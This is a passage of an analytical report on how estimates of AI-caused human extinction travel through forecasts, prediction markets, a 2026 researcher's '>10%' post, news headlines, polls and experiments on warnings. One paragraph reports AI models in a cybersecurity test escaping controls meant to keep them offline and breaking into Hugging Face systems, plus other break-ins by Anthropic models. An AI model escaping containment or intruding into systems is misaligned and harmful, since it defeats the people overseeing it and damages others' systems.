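Advocates quote Metaculus dates in much the same way as reporters quote Kokotajlo's. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* According to the page, Metaculus users estimated in 2021 that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049, and their estimate moved to 2037 a year later and 2033 the year after that. Yudkowsky and Soares use these figures to argue that experts keep being surprised by how fast AI moves, which is a fair argument for those years. But each date summarizes many people's probability distributions, and doesn't mean that anyone expected general AI in that particular year. The argument also depends on which years are chosen, since Kokotajlo's medians moved later during 2025.

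Metaculus users have a reason to be accurate about AGI dates, since they can expect to see the answer and receive their scores. They lack that reason when forecasting extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a score if it happened, as Growiec and Prettner pointed out in their warning about the site's 5% figure. The problem is worse in prediction markets, even though traders bet real money.

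Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI has wiped out humanity by 2100, and it sells for 20 cents. The buyer loses 20 cents if people survive, and if they don't, nobody is left to collect or pay the dollar. The seller keeps the 20 cents if people survive, so even a trader who thinks the risk is 50% will make more by betting on survival. If people trade for profit, the price should fall towards zero whatever they believe about the risk.

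Even if traders think the risk of extinction by 2100 is negligible, the market price won't fall all the way to zero. At a price of 5 cents, someone who bets on survival puts up 95 cents and gets $1 in 2100, a return of about 0.07% a year. Almost any savings account pays more, so traders have little reason to push the price lower. A market could therefore show a 5% chance of extinction when all its traders think the risk is negligible, or when half of them think it is very high. A journalist who reports the price as the traders' estimate of the risk would be reporting something closer to a side effect of interest rates.

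People have tried betting on AI catastrophe by paying the pessimist first, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. But these terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone with no fear of AI might accept if they needed the cash.

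## One researcher's "more than 10%" in September 2026

Evan Hubinger posted his estimate on the social network X without a model or explanation, as one sentence in a reply to a former colleague. It probably reached far more people in 2026 than the AI Futures Project's dates, which come with a published model and pages of explanation. Because Hubinger's original sentence is so short, it is easy to check how newspapers, critics and politicians used it over the next two weeks.

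### The posts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) says he had moved there from OpenAI only in July. Coxon explained his resignation in seven posts on X. In the first, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote, without giving a probability, that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

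Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied 83 minutes later. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of researchers' posts from that week, reproduces his reply. He called Coxon correct and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

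Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" about the number, so the 10% is his own figure, not Anthropic's. His timeframe also differs from Coxon's. "By the end of the decade" leaves a little over four years, while "within the next decade" most naturally means ten. But Hubinger had just called Coxon correct, so a reader could easily assume they meant the same date.

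Hubinger also posted a clarification, quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He thought "the risk from present models is low" and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. He did not change his estimate of more than 10%. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, noted that he did not spell out how AI might kill everyone.

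Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, though Fortune (2026) noted that they had mostly criticized OpenAI. The best known of them, Jan Leike, reached 6 million views in 2024. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views by 10 September, and the Coxon post it quoted had 24.1 million. The estimate therefore got more views than the claim it supported, but Coxon's first post, the most viewed, mentions neither a probability nor extinction. Views also don't count people, since someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views, but the Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described the posts as "seen by 100 million people".

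paddo thinks the thread spread because senior insiders confirmed it, when companies had met earlier resignations with silence. That is plausible but hard to test. Coxon also had help from the *Wall Street Journal*, which published a story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread went up.

Anthropic first told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, saying that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk "that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He also accused the industry of having lied about the risks for too long (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on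 improving AI models, whereas Amodei wrote that the slower pace he wanted did not mean halting training. His "something goes seriously wrong" is also much vaguer than Hubinger's "kill all humans", so his agreement is weak evidence that he accepts the 10%.

### What the headlines kept

Most outlets kept the ten-year time frame, including Fox LA, Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and PinkNews in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left it out of its headline. So did *Shut It Down* (2026), from the South African site Briefly, which also wrongly described Hubinger as a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon.

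Two writers replaced Hubinger's ten-year period with 2030. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's date, dropped the "more than" and attributed the result to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's sentence exactly but a few paragraphs later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger may well think the risk varies from year to year, since he fears sudden self-improvement, but he did not write 2030.

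Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that "it" was above 10%. CBS News, Tom's Hardware and PinkNews merged these into a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which expresses the uncertainty twice. Read literally, the merged version gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is higher than the chance that it does so. If AI had a 10% chance of becoming able to, and then an even chance of doing it, the risk of extinction would be 5%. Most readers probably take "could" as a redundant hedge. Hubinger's wording makes it easy to merge the two statements wrongly, because it is unclear what his "it" refers to. PinkNews put the merged sentence in quotation marks, although he never wrote it.

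News coverage dropped the words "I personally think" more often than any other part of Hubinger's statement. Nearly every outlet identified him by his job at Anthropic and then had him "say" or "warn" that the chance was 10%, which sounds like a finding. Gaydio, a British radio station, opened its story with "There is a more than 10% chance" and named the source only at the end of the sentence. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* answered its own yes-or-no question with "Over 10% Chance". One of the exceptions is a brief report by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, which begins by saying that Hubinger "personally thinks" so.

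The table compares ten versions, using the opening sentence for GDN Online, Gaydio and TMTPost and the headline for the others.

| Source | Marks the figure as his belief | Period | Puts "chance" together with "could" or "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMTPost | Yes | Ten years | No |
| GDN Online | Yes | Ten years | Yes |
| Fox LA | No | Ten years | No |
| Tom's Hardware | No | Ten years | Yes |
| PinkNews | No | Ten years | Yes |
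| NDTV | No | Ten years | Yes |
| Gaydio | No | Ten years | Yes |
| CBS News | No | None | Yes |
| Briefly | No | None | No |
| Chen | No, and credits Coxon | By 2030 | No |

Only TMTPost kept all three features. Ten versions can't show how common each change was across all the coverage or what readers understood, but anyone can confirm the changes by comparing each version with Hubinger's two sentences. Most of the changes seem to come from ordinary shortening, since even the outlets that dropped something from the headline often quoted him in full further down.

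Tom's Hardware added a joking subheading, "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", which refers to a struggling American football team. It is the only comparison with another probability in any of these headlines. Kunreuther's experiments about chemical plants suggest that comparisons help people only when they are fairly detailed, so this one probably doesn't help much.

Scribner instead wrote that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. "Non-zero" covers almost every published view. Scribner's own list runs from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". "Acknowledged" also suggests that the researchers had admitted a known fact, but Hubinger had given a personal estimate.

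Others left out the number. In the summary of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Chivers (2026) gave only the warning in the headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Leaving it out avoids giving a personal guess too much authority, but a reader who sees only an "extinction warning" can't tell whether the speaker meant 10% or 90%, which makes the deterministic construal error easier to make.

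### What the other researchers agreed with

Many researchers backed Coxon and Hubinger within days, and the press tended to count them as one group. Few of them endorsed the 10%.

Hinton came closest to Hubinger's figure when he called 10% reasonable on *Newsnight* the day after the posts. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior people tend to be more worried. He gave no figure in that post, and he described a wider range of outcomes than Hubinger did. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that such fears were common among her peers and that no viable scientific plan exists for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers think they are building something that could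 kill everyone.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his own probabilities "on literal extinction", but he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

Chivers reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a passage that Axios quotes, he expected people to lose control permanently if someone built superintelligence without better alignment, in which case "most people could die". Chivers' headline put Christiano behind a "human extinction warning", but loss of control is a different event from extinction, and his statements were broader and more conditional than Hubinger's.

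These replies are good evidence that fear of catastrophe is common inside the companies, but weaker evidence for any particular probability. The people who chose to reply were not a random sample of AI staff, and several were answering Coxon, who hadn't given a probability.

### Alarm, blunder, marketing or hunch

Axios thought people outside the companies were hearing the estimate as a safety alarm. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still didn't know how to make it safe. Hinton's bus and Harari's plane made a similar point, but here the warning comes from the manufacturer. An outsider who says 10% may be wrong about the machine, but people who hear it from the safety chief also learn that the company is going ahead anyway.

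In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, his essay on the posts, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses Anthropic's staff of admitting that they are building a weapon of mass destruction. He doesn't accept the probability, because he doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still wants the companies to stop developing agents that run unsupervised for long periods with hacking tools, and he welcomes Gary Marcus's call for a consumer boycott. He calls the posts a threat in his title, but a threat expresses an intention to do harm, and Hubinger described an outcome that he wants to prevent. Newport also writes that the researchers declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither of the posts he quotes contains such a statement.

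Commentators disagreed about whether the post helped or hurt Anthropic. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, called Hubinger's reply "a move no public relations team would have signed off on". Axios reported that people widely saw it as either a communications gaffe or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", a few weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The marketing theory is that people will assume a product that could end the world must be very powerful.

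The timing and the *Wall Street Journal* story are the best evidence for the marketing theory, but a prepared news story is normal for anyone who resigns with a message. Coxon left before his first shares vested, according to paddo. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence would be odd to advertise to investors. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the staff were frightened and not doing "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's editors asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way once the listing brought in billions. Fear may still help to sell AI, but the evidence makes a deliberate campaign by these people unlikely.

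Other critics objected to the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the COVID pandemic, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks to compare and populations to study. Gold, a software engineer, calls publishing the figure "wildly irresponsible" and adds that Hubinger graduated only in 2019. The political scientist Ian Bremmer raised the same doubt about Coxon, replying that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*).

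Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign" and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge to base it on. The headlines support Gold's point about how people hear it, since eight of the ten versions in the table dropped any sign that the figure was a belief. But Hubinger had presented it as one, so the people who shortened his statement bear some of the responsibility.

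Gold wants researchers to warn people and explain the dangers without giving probabilities. Wolfe did roughly that, and his post had 506,000 views when Hubinger's had 40.2 million. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Wolfe has a less senior job and joined the discussion later, but it suggests why a researcher who wants to be heard might prefer a number. Without a number, readers also have to guess how likely the danger is, and people interpret the same words very differently.

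Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing and from who profits by them. She points to more than 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In one, scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Her examples show that present harms are real and, as far as the incomplete data go, rising, but not that people who worry about extinction pay less attention to them.

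### What lawmakers asked for

Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what people are supposed to do. The complaint is only partly fair, because Coxon asked AI researchers to speak up, hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and suggested a temporary ban to prevent a global race. He had little to offer an ordinary reader, but politicians could take up several of his ideas.

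American lawmakers of both parties responded within three days, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News as *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on the television programme *The View*. According to paddo, he also called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the House Speaker to convene a "special session on AI". Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was writing a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and wanted it to make companies test their models with government experts.

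None of the lawmakers Reuters quoted repeated the 10%, and most of what they asked for predated the posts. Thune had told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", the phrase Cruz used in September. Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits that month. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after the posts, but the legislature had passed it earlier.

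Lawmakers also had other reasons to be alarmed. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped the controls that kept them off the internet and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models and found a fourth in the week of the posts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned, a day before Coxon resigned, that the world was unprepared. Security specialists Hall interviewed thought the break-ins called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said the break-ins had "generally been security incidents", a kind of problem that people know how to work on.

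Too much was happening at once for anyone to separate the effect of Hubinger's number from the effect of the break-ins, and a poll taken that month would have the same difficulty. For example, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, organized a Senate briefing for 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, describes a private, hour-long session for senators of both parties with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak. News of the briefing came out the day after Hubinger's post, but Sanders attributed it to the breach and the attention AI had received "in recent weeks", and he was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

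The companies also responded, though again not only to the posts. That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was open to slowing development, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI had already endorsed mandatory national safety requirements. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was interested in working with others on the pace of new releases. On 13 September, paddo pointed out that a government review framework from August was still voluntary and unpublished.

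The clearest political use of Hubinger's post came from Britain. The day after it appeared, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to call for a new multinational treaty on AI and cited Hubinger's comments, Gaydio reported. Hubinger's post contains an estimate but no request to governments, while Coxon wanted international restraint but had given no number. Jones therefore used Hubinger's comments to support something close to Coxon's request, much as Chen had attached Hubinger's figure to Coxon's date.

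## What polls show the public believes

Five days after Hubinger's post, pollsters were asking Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. In polls on this subject since 2023, the share of Americans who appear to take the danger seriously ranges from 4% to 78%. Opinion has shifted in that time, but most of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Pollsters have asked how concerned people are, how likely they think extinction is, whether they expect it within a set number of years and how it compares with other dangers. The same person can reasonably sound worried on one of these questions and calm on another.

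### Concerned about what?

In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Eighteen percent were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, according to Rethink Priorities (2023). Rethink Priorities, a research organization, ran its own poll that April to check results like this one.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may have understood the question differently. Some may have reported how likely they thought the outcome was, some how terrible it would be, and some how anxious they felt. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance but can't imagine anything worse could honestly answer "very concerned", while someone who gives it a 30% chance but never thinks about it could answer "not very concerned". Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so the answers are probably weaker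 evidence of how likely people think it is than a reader would assume.

Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot.

The YouGov question is still useful for tracking changes because the company has repeated it. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports 61% and 44% in September 2026. The rise among liberals may not mean that their estimate of the probability has changed. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and some people's answers may partly reflect what they think of him.

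In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 adults about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That is lower than the 46% who were concerned about AI alone in 2023, though it should be at least as high, because "a technology" includes AI as well as others such as nuclear weapons. AI researchers' answers on loss of control showed the same inconsistency.

The highest figure for concern comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, more than YouGov found among either liberals or conservatives that month. Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with, since AI could threaten human survival without ending it. The headline of International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten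 Human Survival* (2026) described this concern as fear, although nearly half of the 73% said they were only "somewhat" concerned.

### How likely, and by when

Poll answers about how likely AI is to cause human extinction depend heavily on the period the question covers. A 2023 YouGov poll set no time limit, and 17% of Americans thought extinction very likely, while another 27% thought it somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

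The 9% and 22% are directly comparable because only the period changed. YouGov's 44% also came from different answer options. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which some people who answered "somewhat likely" to YouGov would probably have chosen instead.

Two more recent polls without a time limit differ even more. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought such an outcome likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of voters polled for the magazine The Argument the following summer thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI. It seems unlikely that half of the people who expected extinction changed their minds in about seven months, especially since other polls show attitudes to AI getting worse over roughly the same period. The Argument's poll covered only registered voters, and the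 two polls used different pollsters and wording, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many Americans expect extinction.

Some pollsters attach conditions to their questions, as experts do to their estimates. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree without being worried. "Significant harm" can also mean much less than extinction.

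Few pollsters ask for a percentage, though percentages would be easier to compare with a p(doom). Coleman and colleagues asked for the probability of extinction from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. An American who gave that answer might well have told another pollster that extinction was unlikely, or that they were very concerned about it.

In its daily question on 10 September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 90% could both reasonably answer "realistic".

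### AI against other dangers

People seem much less worried about AI when they compare it with other ways the world might end. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI came fifth with 16%, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice in 2023, an estimated 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

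As with the "only 3%" of AI researchers, a low ranking doesn't show that people think the danger is small.

The question format also affects which side looks more worried. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but in YouGov's concern question a year later, liberals were far more worried than conservatives. Climate change probably explains the difference, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on it, compared with 12% of Republicans. The six-point gap between the parties on AI is uncertain because the samples included only a few hundred people per party, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats made AI their top choice.

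The table sets these questions side by side. All the polls are American.

| What the question measured | Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, 2023 | Adults | 46% |
| The same | YouGov, September 2026 | Adults | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | 73% |
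| Extinction likely, no time limit | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Adults | 53% |
| The same | The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
| Extinction at least moderately likely within ten years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 9% |
| The same, within fifty years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 22% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adults | 16% |

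Polls of this size usually have a sampling error of two to four percentage points, so chance can't explain gaps of twenty points or more.

### One poll and its headlines

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico on 13–15 September, while Hubinger's and Coxon's posts were still in the news. It asked them to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The figures below come from two reports of the poll, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026).

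| Size of the risk | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | |

The remaining 15% or so gave no answer. A journalist could accurately report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a risk, depending on the minimum size of risk counted. As with the surveys of AI researchers, the choice of threshold affects the impression the result gives. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, gave the 78% first, under a headline that translates roughly as "Most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real".

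Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counts everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk as fearful. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) uses the same cutoff but calls these people terrified, though the article itself correctly reports "at least" a moderate chance. Public First had asked about the size of the risk, and people can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. Without the 26% who called it moderate, the total falls below half.

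Anadolu Agency's *Anket* reported in Turkish that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's rated the risk as "moderate", but those were the shares who rated it moderate or higher. It also put the share who chose "moderate" at a third, when it was 26%. The agency's English report, which The Express Tribune carried, got both right. Sputnik wrongly attributed the 10% estimate to two Anthropic employees, one of whom, Coxon, had given no number.

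The answers are ambiguous. "Almost certain" could mean that extinction is almost certain, or that there is almost certainly some risk of it. Landymore took it the second way, writing that 17% were almost certain AI "could" wipe everyone out. If these people meant that extinction is almost certain, they are more pessimistic than nearly every expert who has published a figure, but if they meant only that there is some risk, Hinton would agree with them. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning either, and a person who shared Hubinger's estimate could have ticked "significant", "moderate" or "small". The poll therefore can't show whether the public is more or less pessimistic than the experts.

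The Politico poll's stated margin of error was 2.2 points, which is what a simple random sample of 2,064 people would give. A CBS News (2026) poll from May had the same number of respondents but a margin of 2.7 points, because CBS allowed for the weighting that makes a sample match the population. The Politico poll's true margin is probably a little wider than stated, but still much smaller than the 41-point gap between "at least significant" and "at least small".

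### Whether opinion moved in September

Measuring whether the September posts changed people's minds requires polls that asked the same question shortly before and after them. Quinnipiac did this with one question, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March.

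This is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows no effect. But it is about daily life, so it doesn't rule out a change in beliefs about extinction. A person who had just become afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work in the meantime.

YouGov's repeated question is about extinction, but its earlier figures are from 2023, so the rise among liberals could have happened at any time over the following three years. Other YouGov reports point to growing concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the warnings, describes a similar trend in Britain.

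Some of that rise must have happened before the posts. In trend figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026), published before September, found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Anyone who measured the posts' effect by comparing a poll from late September with one from 2025 would credit Hubinger and Coxon with a change that was already under way. The summer's AI break-ins make the effect even harder to isolate.

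Comparing different pollsters' questions before and after would be even less reliable. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose that answer and only 9% said AI did more good, whereas Quinnipiac found that 34% expected more good. Rethink Priorities ran into the same problem in 2023. It estimated that 48% expected more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll two months earlier had found 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of a more frightening machine.

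### Believing it and voting on it

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of all voters both thought so and named AI as a top issue. That is about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters (4 in 73). The poll's figures are rounded, so these fractions are rough, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue.

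Jain's headline describes the 25% as people who "don't care", which goes too far. Voters had only two choices, so someone who put the cost of living first and healthcare second could not also pick AI, however much they cared about it. Still, the gap between what people believe and what they prioritize is wide, and it matches the low rank that participants in Coleman and colleagues' study gave extinction.

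Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Polls on everyday worries support this. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI was more closely tied to expecting it to do more harm than good than to a belief in extinction. In YouGov's survey on technology, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own.

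Voters may also have seen little point in choosing a candidate based on AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders report a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which few Americans thought either party was better at handling the issue.

Salience can change quickly, Jain pointed out, comparing AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would raise the salience of AI in the same way. The poll also predates the September posts. By October, Ortutay and Sanders write, data centres had become prominent in major political races, though a dispute over a data centre may have nothing to do with extinction.

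### Slowing down and stopping

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and fewer want it to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly.

The share of people who say they want to stop AI development depends on the options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The Politico question seems not to have included slowing down, so people who would have preferred that had to choose between pausing and continuing,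 or give no answer.

Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" had signed and that other leaders disagreed, and found 51% support. Support was well ahead of opposition in both polls, which is better evidence of public opinion than either percentage.

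In the Politico poll, 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead, according to Sputnik. The margin was much wider in Quinnipiac's poll, where Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies by 86% to 9%, even if the standards slowed development. Most people seem to want caution, but their support weakens when they are asked about falling behind other countries.

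### Believing people they don't trust

Many published estimates of AI risk come from people who work at AI companies, and most Americans don't trust the leaders of those companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. In the CBS News poll from May, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

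In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings about extinction, and only 26% thought the leaders gave them to make their products seem powerful or important. A person can believe that an executive is frightened and still not trust that executive to handle the danger. People may also find it easier to believe an executive who warns about their own product than one who makes promises about it.

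People can also believe that a speaker is sincere without accepting the speaker's number. Gold and Shendruk, for example, rejected Hubinger's figure without calling him a liar. The poll measured whether people thought the warnings were honest, so it doesn't show whether they thought them well founded.

The public lacks confidence in government on AI, as well as in the companies. In the May poll, 67% of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure the appropriate use of AI, and in October the same share disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

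## Experiments on warnings about AI

Experiments can isolate how a warning changes people's opinions, which polls can't do because too much else happens between one poll and the next. Researchers choose at random who reads the warning, then compare those people with the rest. A few teams have done this with warnings about AI. They have varied the theme of the warning, the date attached to it and the argument behind it, but almost never the probability.

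### Extinction headlines and present harms

Shendruk's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing is a common one, known as the distraction hypothesis. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

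Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, these presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a source of harm today, or a benefit. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

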